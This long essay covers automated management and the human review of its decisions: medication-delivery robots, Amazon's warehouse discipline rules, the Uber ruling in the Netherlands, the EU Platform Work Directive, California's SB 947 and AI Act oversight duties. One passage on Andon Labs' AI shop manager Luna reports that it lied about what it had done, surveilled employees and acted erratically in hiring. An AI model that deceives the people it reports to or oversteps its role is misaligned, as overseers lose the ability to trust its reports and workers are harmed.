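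Many patients would assume that a dose due at 18:00 has to be taken at 18:00. Telling them that they can safely wait until 22:00 makes it easier to ask about the dose first. The prescriber or pharmacist should set the limit, because it depends on the patient as well as the drug. As the limit approaches, the robot should remind the nurse, because repeated reminders to the patient would pressure someone who is waiting for an answer.

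Some doses can't wait, such as insulin for a patient whose blood sugar is dangerously high. The robot might then say, "This dose is urgent. A nurse is coming now to give it and answer your questions." The hospital should get a person to the bedside faster when a dose is urgent, and it must make sure the promised nurse comes.

The robot's tone should be calm and matter-of-fact. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* cites a finding by Goetz and colleagues that people comply more when a robot's tone matches the seriousness of the task. That helps when the dose is correct, but patients may also comply when it is wrong, which is another reason not to judge the announcement by how many patients take their tablets. Patients who are confused, sedated or unable to understand the announcement need a nurse to check the medicine and give it to them.

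A hospital could test the notice with volunteers and dummy tablets before using it on patients. A doctor would tell each volunteer about a change in dose, and later a robot would bring either the new dose or a different one. Some volunteers would hear only "Please take your tablets", and others would hear the full notice. The researchers would count the wrong doses taken and the correct ones refused. About 60 people per group would usually be enough to detect a fall in wrong doses taken from 60% to 35%. If the full notice made people refuse many more correct doses but no more wrong ones, the hospital should keep a nurse in charge of announcing changes.

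## Automated warnings and dismissals in Amazon warehouses

A warehouse worker who disregards an automated warning can lose his job, whereas a patient who doubts a robot's announcement can leave the tablets in the bag and the hospital will still treat her. Amazon's warehouses are the best-documented example of large-scale automated management because labour disputes have made some of the company's internal rules and figures public.

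### Three hundred dismissals in Baltimore

In September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon answered a dismissed worker's complaint in a letter to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces workers' right to organise. The letter became public the following April, when Lecher (2019), in *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system*, reported the lawyer's statement that Amazon had fired "hundreds" of people at one site. CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* puts the number at about 300 full-time workers fired for inefficiency at the Baltimore warehouse between August 2017 and September 2018, roughly 10% of its workforce.

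The system tracked each worker's productivity and compared it with a target. It also recorded "time off task", the periods when a worker stopped scanning packages. It automatically issued a warning when a worker missed the target or left the station without explanation, according to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*. Managers asked workers about absences every day, including trips to the toilet, and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them. After several warnings, the lawyer wrote, the system automatically fired the worker.

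Technical.ly quotes the lawyer as writing that the system generated warnings and dismissals over quality or productivity "without input from supervisors". It also reports Amazon's statement that supervisors could override the system. After the letter became public, Amazon said it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed anyone, and that its own lawyer had made a mistake.

Amazon had a reason to emphasise automation to the NLRB and play it down to the press. The NLRB's case record, *Amazon, Inc* (2018), lists a Baltimore charge that the company retaliated against workers for acting together. The date and place suggest that the lawyer was answering this charge. If a computer had dismissed the worker over his numbers, no supervisor could have singled him out. But dismissal by computer sounded callous to the public. The number of warnings that managers cancelled would be better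 evidence than either version.

### Thirty minutes off task

The rules are clearer for a warehouse on Staten Island, New York, where Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023) set out how managers should penalise time off task. Raw Story's *New documents reveal harsh scrutiny Amazon workers toil under in warehouses* (2022) had reported some of the thresholds from an NLRB filing.

The software added up every gap of at least five minutes. Managers then subtracted 12 minutes for team meetings and 17 minutes for each of two paid breaks, or 46 minutes in all. The penalty depended on how much time was left and on any warnings in the previous 12 months.

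| Time off task in a day | No earlier warning | After a first warning | After a final warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 minutes | First written warning | Final warning | Dismissal |
| 60–119 minutes | Final warning | Final warning | Dismissal |
| 120 minutes or more | Dismissal | Dismissal | Dismissal |

Suppose a worker's gaps add up to 85 minutes. After the subtraction, 39 minutes remain, enough for a first warning. If the manager accepts that a tracking fault caused ten of those minutes, 29 remain and the worker gets no warning. Three days with 30 minutes each could lead to dismissal. For someone who works 200 ten-hour shifts a year, that is 90 minutes out of 2,000 hours.

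The software added up the gaps, and people carried out every step after that. A manager had to hold a "seek to understand" conversation to find out whether a real obstacle had stopped the worker. The human resources department (HR) had to approve any warning, and had to join the conversation if the worker might get a final warning or lose their job. This supports Amazon's claim that people make the decision, at least for time off task on Staten Island. The lawyer's remark about supervisors concerned quality and productivity, so the guidelines don't disprove the remark.

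The software determined which workers managers questioned. Each shift, a manager had to find the "top offender". If that person had a good excuse, the manager could move on to the worker with the next highest total, so a successful challenge might only shift the questions to a colleague.

### What a worker could say

The worker usually knew why the scanner had stopped, but if nobody else had seen the obstacle, the manager had to decide whether to believe the worker or the scanner's record. Reuters' *Behind Amazon’s 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) describes such a dispute in Connecticut. Roshawn Heslop, who worked on the loading dock, said he had left his post to fetch a tool. His manager was sceptical, and Heslop swore. The manager emailed HR three times urging them to discipline him for his language, and they eventually put him on probation. A worker who wants to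 challenge a manager has to stay calm while someone with power over his job questions his honesty.

Workers also had little time to find a witness. Managers on Staten Island had to deliver a warning by the end of the worker's next shift. A New Jersey worker got a reprimand at 2:57 a.m. for being off task for six minutes earlier that night, Reuters reports.

Staten Island workers could appeal certain penalties to the site leader or to a panel made up mostly of hourly workers. The panel is a safeguard because colleagues know the job and have no production target to defend. But agency staff and anyone with less than 90 days of continuous employment could not use it. These people probably knew the least about the rules and had the fewest colleagues to back them.

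The robots in the laboratory could only ask people to carry on. Polish participants who worked more slowly for a robot lost nothing, but Amazon would have recorded the same slowness as a low rate. Gerald Bryson, who counted stock for Amazon on Staten Island, first received a written warning about errors. He told Reuters that he then slowed down to count properly, and Amazon faulted him for counting 295 items an hour when it expected 478. He eventually worked fast and accurately enough to earn praise, but his feet swelled and his body ached.

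Bryson did this without a robot standing over him. He described worrying about "whether you're going to have a job tomorrow".

### When managers overrule the software

A line manager could stop a warning but had little reason to, since letting it go ahead followed the guidelines. A manager who excused the worker had to vouch for an explanation that was often hard to check, and would probably still have to answer for the department's low output. getAbstract's *Inside the Life of an Amazon Warehouse Manager*, a summary of interviews with nine current and former managers, describes targets that the company raised once managers had met them, and performance meetings that often ended in tears.

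Managers may not have known enough to defend a worker. A former Amazon executive told BloombergQuint that bosses had sometimes become little more than "faces behind laptops". A manager who is rarely on the floor can't easily tell whether a worker stopped because a conveyor broke or because they were having a long chat.

A dispute that became public in July 2026 suggests that managers overrule software when it threatens their own results. Amazon was testing a program that recommends moving workers between parts of a warehouse and rechecks staffing every few minutes. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that managers ignored its recommendations or found loopholes to add staff hours, particularly when they feared being left with too few people. newmoney's *Amazon* reports that one manager asked engineers to turn the program off immediately and let him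 explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to suspend enforcement.

These managers knew what the software was getting wrong. El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* lists complaints that it removed staff after brief dips in the number of packages and took people from critical areas. The managers had colleagues with the same complaint and someone who could act on it immediately. A worker who gets a warning rarely has any of this, and the warning does not threaten the manager's output the way the software's errors did.

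Amazon planned to restrict the managers. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes a planning document that lists "hard enforcement" as the goal for 2026, and IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026) reports that the company also began tracking manual changes more closely. Amazon replied that it was running a pilot at a few US warehouses, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the quotations came from an early plan and did not describe the current system.

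According to the planning documents, Amazon can't measure an algorithm's accuracy unless managers follow it. This is partly right, because if managers override every recommendation they dislike, nobody finds out whether those recommendations would have worked. Some managers also edited time records to hide staff hours, so they were not always exercising good judgement. But Amazon could test the algorithm without permanently removing the override, by enforcing its recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and comparing how many packages each shift processed.

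HR sometimes protected workers where line managers did not. A former manager quoted by Fortune (2022) said write-ups had become a joke because HR would cancel them, and it was "almost impossible to get fired". Amazon was short of workers at the time. The protection depended on that shortage, so it could disappear once hiring became easier.

A New York Times investigation, reprinted by SHRM, an association for HR professionals, found that Amazon's system for personal leave jammed during the pandemic and sent many workers job-abandonment notices. HR staff rushed to save their jobs, but some workers were still fired by mistake.

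Amazon could afford to have an independent reviewer examine each warning. According to Reuters, its managers issued more than 13,000 "disciplines" on Staten Island in the year to April 2020, including warnings, suspensions and dismissals. That is about 250 a week. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 125 hours a week, which is work for about three full-time staff in a warehouse with 5,300 workers. The reviewers would need authority to cancel a warning, and their pay should not depend on the warehouse's output.

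### Fines, quotas and Amazon's own changes

Amazon said in June 2021 that it would average time off task over a longer, unspecified period before a manager raised it with a worker. Over five shifts, for example, 40 minutes off task on one day and none on the other four would average eight minutes, so a single bad day would matter much less. Amazon also told Reuters that the old write-ups did not accurately reflect its current policies and that some managers had wrongly disciplined workers instead of coaching them.

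During the pandemic, Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining people for working too slowly. According to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, an internal study found that this lowered the risk of injury, as did giving workers more time off. The study team asked Amazon to make both policies permanent, but its leaders refused because productivity might suffer. Amazon rejects the Senate report's premise, arguing that if it were true, injuries would have risen as the warehouses became faster. But better equipment could reduce injuries overall even if the threat of discipline still caused some.

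In France, the data regulator CNIL objected to the measuring itself. Press reports and employees' complaints prompted it to investigate in 2019, according to the law firm Willkie. In January 2024 it announced a €32 million fine against Amazon's French warehouse business. Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over ‘intrusive staff surveillance’* (2024) reports that CNIL considered it illegal to track how long workers' scanners were inactive, and excessive to measure how quickly workers scanned items and to keep all the data the system collected.

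Reuters reported in *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring* (2024) that Amazon had appealed. On 23 December 2025, France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million and ruled that some of the real-time productivity tracking was lawful, according to PPC Land. Employers in France can therefore still measure some of their workers' productivity minute by minute. Data protection rules help because no worker has to confront a manager, but this case took six years from the first inspections to the ruling. It also concerned surveillance, not the right to have a human review a dismissal.

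California requires warehouses to tell workers their quotas. The state fined Amazon $5.9 million because, according to its labour commissioner, the company had not done so at two warehouses and had then disciplined workers who did not know why. Amazon told SHRM that it has no fixed quotas, that it judges each person over a long period against how the whole site is performing, and that employees can check their own performance at any time.

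Even if Amazon's description is accurate, a target based on colleagues' performance is a problem for workers because it moves. Someone who scans 300 items an hour all year can be average in January and too slow in June if everyone else speeds up. That person can't work out from last week's figures how fast to work tonight. To challenge a warning properly, a worker needs to know before the shift starts what rate will be acceptable.

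A federal bill, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, would require employers to disclose quotas and would ban dangerously fast ones. Senator Markey's office (2024) reports that he introduced it in May 2024 and brought back a bipartisan version that September.

### How common automated management is

Few employers measure workers as closely as Amazon did, but most in the countries surveyed use some automated management. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in the United States, Japan, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, carried out for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to New Stardom's *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work*, 90% of firms in the United States and 79% in the European countries use such tools.

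These percentages cover much more than automatic warnings. The OECD asked about 15 uses, from drawing up work schedules to tracking location and punishing poor performance, so a restaurant that uses software only to plan shifts would count the same as a warehouse that measures every pause. Tools that evaluate workers, the closest to Amazon's, were very common only in the United States.

Managers thought that the tools often improved their decisions and their own job satisfaction. They also complained that accountability was unclear, that the software's logic was hard to follow, and that the tools did not adequately protect workers' health. The first two complaints help explain why a manager might let a doubtful warning stand, since it's hard to dispute a number when you can't explain where it came from. But the survey did not include the workers being assessed, so the finding about better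 decisions is only the managers' view.

### Consistent rules and arbitrary bosses

The best argument for automated management is that human managers can be unfair. They may punish one person for a long break and ignore the same break by a friend. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) mentions greater consistency and objectivity as possible benefits, and Digital Trends made a similar case for Amazon's system. Amazon's guidelines were also meant to give the whole Staten Island site one approach.

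The dispute over staffing software also gives some support to this view. One manager objected that the program did not account for the fact that "Henry", who was tall and heavy, was better at chasing packages than "Henrietta", who was 67 and small. This is useful local knowledge if the manager has watched both of them work. But a prejudiced manager would make the same objection to justify giving someone worse jobs because of her age, and a program that ignored age and size would prevent that.

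There is less evidence that the software made discipline consistent in practice. The figures Amazon's lawyer gave for the year to April 2020 work out to about 3.6 disciplines per worker in Robbinsville, New Jersey, 2.5 on Staten Island and 1.0 in North Haven, Connecticut. High turnover makes these ratios rough, and the warehouses may have done different work. Still, a gap this wide suggests that a worker's chance of a warning depended considerably on the site.

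Amazon could test this by giving managers at several warehouses the same 20 files, with the same gaps and explanations. Half the managers would also see the software's recommended penalty for each file. If those managers' penalties varied less than the others', the software would have made them more consistent.

Consistent penalties can still be wrong. Heslop said he sometimes took walks because of a health condition. Under a rule that counts every five-minute gap, he would reach 30 minutes sooner than other workers. The software should apply the same threshold to everybody, but a person who can find out about the health condition should decide whether a warning makes sense.

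### An AI that hired shop staff

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has gone further than Amazon by giving an AI program the role of employer. The program, Luna, runs a San Francisco shop called Andon Market. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that it started with $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. It told applicants it was an AI when they asked, but did not always mention it otherwise, according to Particle News' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss*.

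Luna made mistakes with staff schedules and ordered far too much of some goods. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds that Luna lied about what it had done in the shop, watched employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

Luna's first dismissal was of a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the shop's attendance policy but forgot it, and someone had to tell it to look the policy up, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after more guidance from Andon Labs. An AI manager that forgets its own rules can't be relied on for the consistency that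 ordinary software like Amazon's offers.

Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. Luna therefore acted as the boss, but the company kept much of the real authority and influenced the dismissal. Most human managers would probably also have dismissed someone who was late for three-quarters of his shifts, so the case does not show whether Andon Labs would stop Luna from dismissing a worker unfairly.

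## Workers' right to have a human overrule the machine

Amazon and Andon Labs chose how much say people had over their software. The law can limit that choice by requiring a human to make or check the decision to dismiss a worker. This helps the worker only if the human considers the case properly. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court did not believe that Uber's reviewers had done so.

### Drivers accused of fraud

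Uber told four drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud, which meant they could no longer earn money through the app. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, three of the messages did not specify what the driver had done, and Uber told all four that the decision was final.

The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. They relied on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law allows it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

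The word "solely" lets companies defend themselves by saying that a human was involved. Uber told the BBC that a specialist team had manually reviewed each case before deactivating the account, according to Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making*. In one 2021 case, Amsterdam's district court accepted Uber's account of its reviews. In another that year, which Uber had not contested, the court ordered the company to reinstate drivers because an algorithm had dismissed them, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021).

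The Court of Appeal rejected Uber's defence on 4 April 2023. Uber had not convinced the judges that its team's review was much more than a symbolic act. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that there had been no personal contact with the drivers.

That omission matters because a reviewer who sees only the software's evidence will usually uphold the software's decision. Suppose the software flags a driver for fraud because the driver's account was active on two phones. The log lists both phones, so the reviewer confirms the fraud finding. A five-minute call to the driver might have revealed that he or she had replaced a broken phone that morning.

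The court also ruled on other automated processes that day. Drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, had asked about its "fraud probability score" and the earnings profiles it kept on them. Other Uber drivers had asked how Uber allocated rides and set prices. The court treated several of these processes as automated decisions too, so Article 22 can apply to decisions that affect a worker's daily income as well as to dismissal.

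The drivers mainly won a right to information. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that Uber could not use trade secrets to justify withholding information relevant to explaining its decisions. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties in a case about two drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day. At that rate, €584,000 equals 146 days of delay. Few drivers could have pursued the case that long without the organisations that supported them.

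The EU's highest court has since made the "solely" defence harder to use. It ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it. An employer who nearly always follows a score would therefore struggle to argue that the score was only advice.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

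Article 22 leaves courts to work out what a human reviewer must do. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is more specific. It applies to companies that organise work through apps or websites, and each EU country has to write the directive's requirements into its own law. Its rules on software protect self-employed drivers and couriers as well as employees.

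Article 10 requires the platform to employ enough people to oversee how automated decisions affect individual workers. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate those effects together with workers' representatives. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that violated workers' rights, it must prevent a repeat, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off.

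Overseers must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the power to override automated decisions. National Law Review compares this to the human oversight that the EU AI Act requires. The platform must not dismiss, discipline or otherwise punish overseers for doing their work. That protection might have helped Amazon managers who wanted to excuse a worker. But without punishing anyone, a platform could still give each overseer 200 cases a day or choose overseers who rarely object.

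A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account, and any other equally harmful decision. Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exception for contracts or consent. It also doesn't specify what the human must look at. A judge could follow the reasoning in the Uber case and hold that someone who only clicks "approve" has not made a decision, but courts have not yet ruled on this.

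Smaller penalties can stay automatic. A program could issue two warnings that no human has read, and the person who then decides whether to dismiss the worker would see a bad record.

Article 11 gives workers the right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, so a platform must explain a decision even if a human took part in it. The platform must provide a contact person with suitable training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons with the worker. For the most serious decisions, such as closing an account or refusing to pay for completed work, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

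The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to give a precise, reasoned reply in writing. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

Two weeks is quick compared with a lawsuit, but the directive does not keep the account open during the review, so the worker may be unable to earn in the meantime. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) cites a survey of food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux who worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. A courier with those hours and earnings could lose up to about €500 while waiting two weeks for the platform to admit a mistake.

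### Four countries met the deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. On 27 October, Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) reported that none had fully done so. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), citing EUobserver, lists Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as the four that met the deadline. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into law, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

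In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight governments, including Germany's, that had not even published a draft. The European Commission can take late countries to court, and in 2025 Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay in adopting a directive on whistleblowers.

Workers in those countries generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until it becomes national law. In the meantime, a German courier can rely on Article 22, which already applies throughout the EU, but not on the two-week deadline or the overseers' protection from reprisal.

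### California's No Robo Bosses Act

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the text, which forbids employers from relying solely on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies on the system "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision.

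The employer may not use the system's output for the decision if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer can't corroborate it. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that flags an employee for chronic absence. If the reviewer discovers that she was on legally protected leave, the employer can't discipline her because of the flag.

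The statute's corroboration requirement is weak because a reviewer may rely on the same data that produced the output instead of consulting personnel files, colleagues' assessments or witnesses. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that the human must bring separate evidence, which would be a much better safeguard than the statute's.

When the employer announces the decision, it must give the employee a separate notice in plain language. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output. It must also name someone to contact and mention the ban on retaliation. The employee can ask for a description of the personal data the system used. The law gives no right to a second review and sets no deadline for answering questions.

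The law applies to private and public employers, but not to their independent contractors. A union can waive it in a collective agreement that protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way, and some aviation and defence work is exempt. The law would apply to the San Francisco shop run by the AI program Luna, so from July 2027 Andon Labs could no longer leave a dismissal there entirely to Luna.

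Employees can't sue under the new law, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), though some may try to use another state law that lets workers enforce the labour code. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the new law, and each violation carries a penalty of $500. In a civil case, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

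Whether a $500 fine is enough depends on how often the state collects it. If each unreviewed decision counted as one violation, an employer would owe $150,000 for 300 dismissals, roughly the number at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse. The law also covers lesser discipline, so a warehouse that disciplined workers 13,000 times in a year, as Amazon's did on Staten Island, could owe $6.5 million. Reviewing those decisions would take about three people, whose wages would be far less than the fines, so an employer that expects inspectors to notice violations has good reason to hire reviewers.

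### From the vetoed bill to the signed one

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. HR Dive quotes his complaint that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses that used harmless tools. He also objected to its limits on using customer ratings, and first wanted to see how well the state's new privacy regulations worked.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, returned with a narrower version in 2026, and the legislature narrowed it further.

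| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947 in April 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Nearly all employment decisions, including hiring | Mainly discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Mainly discipline and dismissal |
| Workers covered | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| When a human must check | The employer relied primarily on the system | The system assisted the decision | The employer relied primarily on the system |
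| What the human must do | Review other evidence | Investigate independently | Corroborate, possibly with the system's own data |
| Notice to workers | Before and after use | After use | After use |

The April version also gave workers the right to a copy of up to 12 months of their own data and let them sue for damages. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators amended the bill to remove the right to sue and replace the copy with a description of the data.

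The most damaging change for workers was to the human reviewer's task. An independent investigation would have required the reviewer to look beyond the software's data. The signed law requires less of the reviewer on this point than the bill Newsom vetoed, although he did not object to that part of the bill in the passages of his veto message that legislators quoted.

### Employers' objections

Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) summarises their case. The groups argued that the April version required a full investigation regardless of whether software had contributed 1% or 99% to a decision. They feared that disclosing evidence would expose confidential interviews, that small mistakes would lead to lawsuits, and that the law would discourage tools that could reduce bias.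 Uber and Lyft added that the bill would weaken protection against fraud and duplicate the appeals they already offered drivers.

Supporters replied that employers could keep using the software as long as a person checked the decisions that led to people losing their jobs. They cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers said they used AI for important decisions about workers, and 20% of those (12% of all managers surveyed) let it make final decisions with no human input. The survey is only a rough guide because it comes from a company that helps people write CVs and relies on managers' own descriptions.

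The employers were right about the 1% case. Reviewers who had to investigate every decision involving software would soon skim the files, much as the doctors in San Francisco clicked past alerts. But the law does not define "primarily", so the employer decides for itself whether it relied primarily on the system and has to send a notice. An employee who gets no notice can't tell whether a person made the decision or the employer misjudged its reliance on the software. It would be better to require a short notice whenever software contributed to a dismissal, and a full investigation only if the employee disputes the facts.

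The Senate committee also described the kind of case the bill was meant to prevent. A man named Diallo lost access to his office and computer systems, and security staff escorted him out, because a laid-off manager had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new system. His current manager could not stop it. The company took three weeks to find the cause and did not pay him for that time.

The law as signed might not have helped him. It excludes software that manages identity and access, which may be what locked him out, and he may have counted as a contractor. He needed a manager with the power to restore his access that afternoon. The directive requires overseers to have the authority to override automated decisions, while California's law only restricts how the employer may use the output.

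The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) lists the California Nurses Association as a supporter of the bill and the California Hospital Association as an opponent. If a hospital disciplined a nurse mainly because software had flagged her use of the dispensing cabinet's override, SB 947 would require someone to corroborate the flag. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that Newsom also signed AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. AB 1979 is more useful to a nurse who doubts a dose, because it concerns the decision about the patient and not just later punishment.

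### One dismissal under both laws

Suppose a warehouse uses rules like Amazon's on Staten Island. A worker who already has a final warning is off task for 39 minutes after the usual deductions, and the software recommends dismissal. A jammed conveyor caused 25 of those minutes, but the scanner's log shows only that she stopped scanning. Without the jam, her total would be 14 minutes, below the 30 that trigger a penalty.

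| | California, from July 2027 | EU, if the employer is a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Human's role | Corroborates the output if the employer relied on it primarily | Takes the decision |
| What the worker receives | A notice that software was the main basis and a human confirmed it | Written reasons by the day the dismissal takes effect |
| What she can request | A description of her own data | An explanation, a conversation with a contact person and a review |
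| Deadline for a reply | None | Two weeks after she asks for a review |

In California, the reviewer could open the scanner log, see 39 minutes and confirm the dismissal in less than a minute. The log would almost certainly match the system's output, because the output was based on it. The barcode scan in San Francisco confirmed the overdose in the same way. The maintenance record would have shown the jam, but the law does not require the reviewer to open it.

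The worker could tell the contact person about the conveyor afterwards, but the employer would have no clear duty to reopen the case. The employer might also argue that the law doesn't apply, because the statute excludes calculators and software that adds up minutes is a calculator. That argument looks weak if the software also recommends a penalty.

Even a conscientious reviewer might not save her job. If the reviewer rejected the 39 minutes, the employer could not use them, but it could still dismiss her, because employers in California can usually dismiss people without giving a reason.

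In Europe, the worker might not be able to use the directive. According to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, a company is a platform if it provides a service at least partly online, provides it at a customer's request, organises paid work as an essential part of that service, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. An online shop with a warehouse arguably meets all four conditions, but its main business is selling goods. Legal 500 warns that many companies outside the gig economy may fall within the directive, so national laws and courts will have to settle whether such a shop counts as a platform. A worker who got her shifts through a staffing app would have a much stronger claim.

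If the directive does apply, the worker can explain the jam to someone who must be competent to discuss it, and the platform has to answer. The reviewer could still reply that the log shows 39 minutes and that no supervisor reported a fault, which would be precise and reasoned but wrong. Even so, she would have put the jam on record within two weeks, while the maintenance data probably still existed, and a court could use that record later.

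If the directive does not apply, she can still rely on Article 22 and her country's unfair dismissal rules. The Uber ruling would help her argue that an approval given without hearing her side was symbolic, although it does not bind courts outside the Netherlands.

Both laws would protect her better if they required the reviewer to hear her side before the dismissal and check one record the software had not used, such as a warehouse's maintenance log or the supervisor's notes. This might take half an hour, and it would have uncovered the jam.

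Inspectors would also need a way to recognise reviewers who approve whatever the software recommends. They could slip 20 files with known errors into a reviewer's normal work, each with an explanation that the maintenance log would confirm. A reviewer who approved most of those dismissals would not be providing a human check, even if she had the training and authority the law requires. This test would be more informative than counting how often reviewers overrule the software, which is not enough because even a perfect reviewer may see no mistakes to correct. If one recommended dismissal in 50 is wrong, there is a 36% chance that a set of 50 files contains no mistakes.

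## Europe's human oversight rule applied to both kinds of robot

The rules on dismissal concern what a person does after software has made a recommendation. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, also covers how companies build these systems. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design systems that people can oversee effectively. It could apply to a program that recommends doses and to one that manages warehouse staff, but the EU has postponed it until December 2027 at the earliest.

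### What overseers must be able to do

The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
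- intervene, or stop the system with a button or something similar so that it halts in a safe state.

The maker must build these abilities into the system or tell the buyer how to provide them. The preprint *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 26 requires the hospital or employer using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

On a ward, the overseer would usually be a nurse or pharmacist, and in a warehouse it would be a manager. Article 14 gives no stop button to the patient who doubts a tablet or the worker who doubts an instruction. It also sets no time limit for answering a doubt and does not protect anyone who stops the machine by mistake. A hospital or employer would have to add these itself.

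### When a robot counts as high-risk

The Act covers only AI systems, which infer from data how to produce their output. A packing robot that follows fixed instructions probably falls outside it, and so does a program that only adds up minutes.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an assessment by an outside body. Those laws include the one on medical devices, according to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*. A program that recommends a dose would probably be high-risk, because medical software that informs treatment usually needs an outside assessment.

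Robots that pack or carry medicines are more likely to count as machinery. The law firm Cooley reports that most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, under an amendment that took effect in July 2026. Comparable requirements must instead be added to the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028, according to Eurogip, a French body concerned with workplace risks.

The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component". Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a function that only assists users or makes a service more efficient is not a safety function. But a system with such a function can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people. The Commission's draft gives the example of a program that saves fuel in a gas appliance but could cause carbon monoxide to form if it failed. By the same reasoning, a program meant to speed up packing could be a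 safety component if a fault might put the wrong tablet in a bag.

Software that manages workers is high-risk because of what it is used for, whether or not it has a robot body. The European Commission's *Employment* lists as examples a scheduler that assigns shifts according to punctuality and ratings, and a tutoring platform that suspends teachers whose score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks. A program that tracks parcels and alerts staff to wrong routes is not high-risk, because it does not evaluate the workers.

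Employers can't avoid the rules just by adding a human reviewer. In another of the Commission's examples, a ride-hailing platform's pay system has formal human oversight, but appeals rarely change the result, and the system still counts as high-risk. Popescu (2026), in *The EU’s New “High-Risk AI” Rulebook*, draws the same conclusion from the draft guidelines.

| System | Likely position | Date |
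|---|---|---|
| AI that scores workers and assigns shifts, pay or dismissals | High-risk | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
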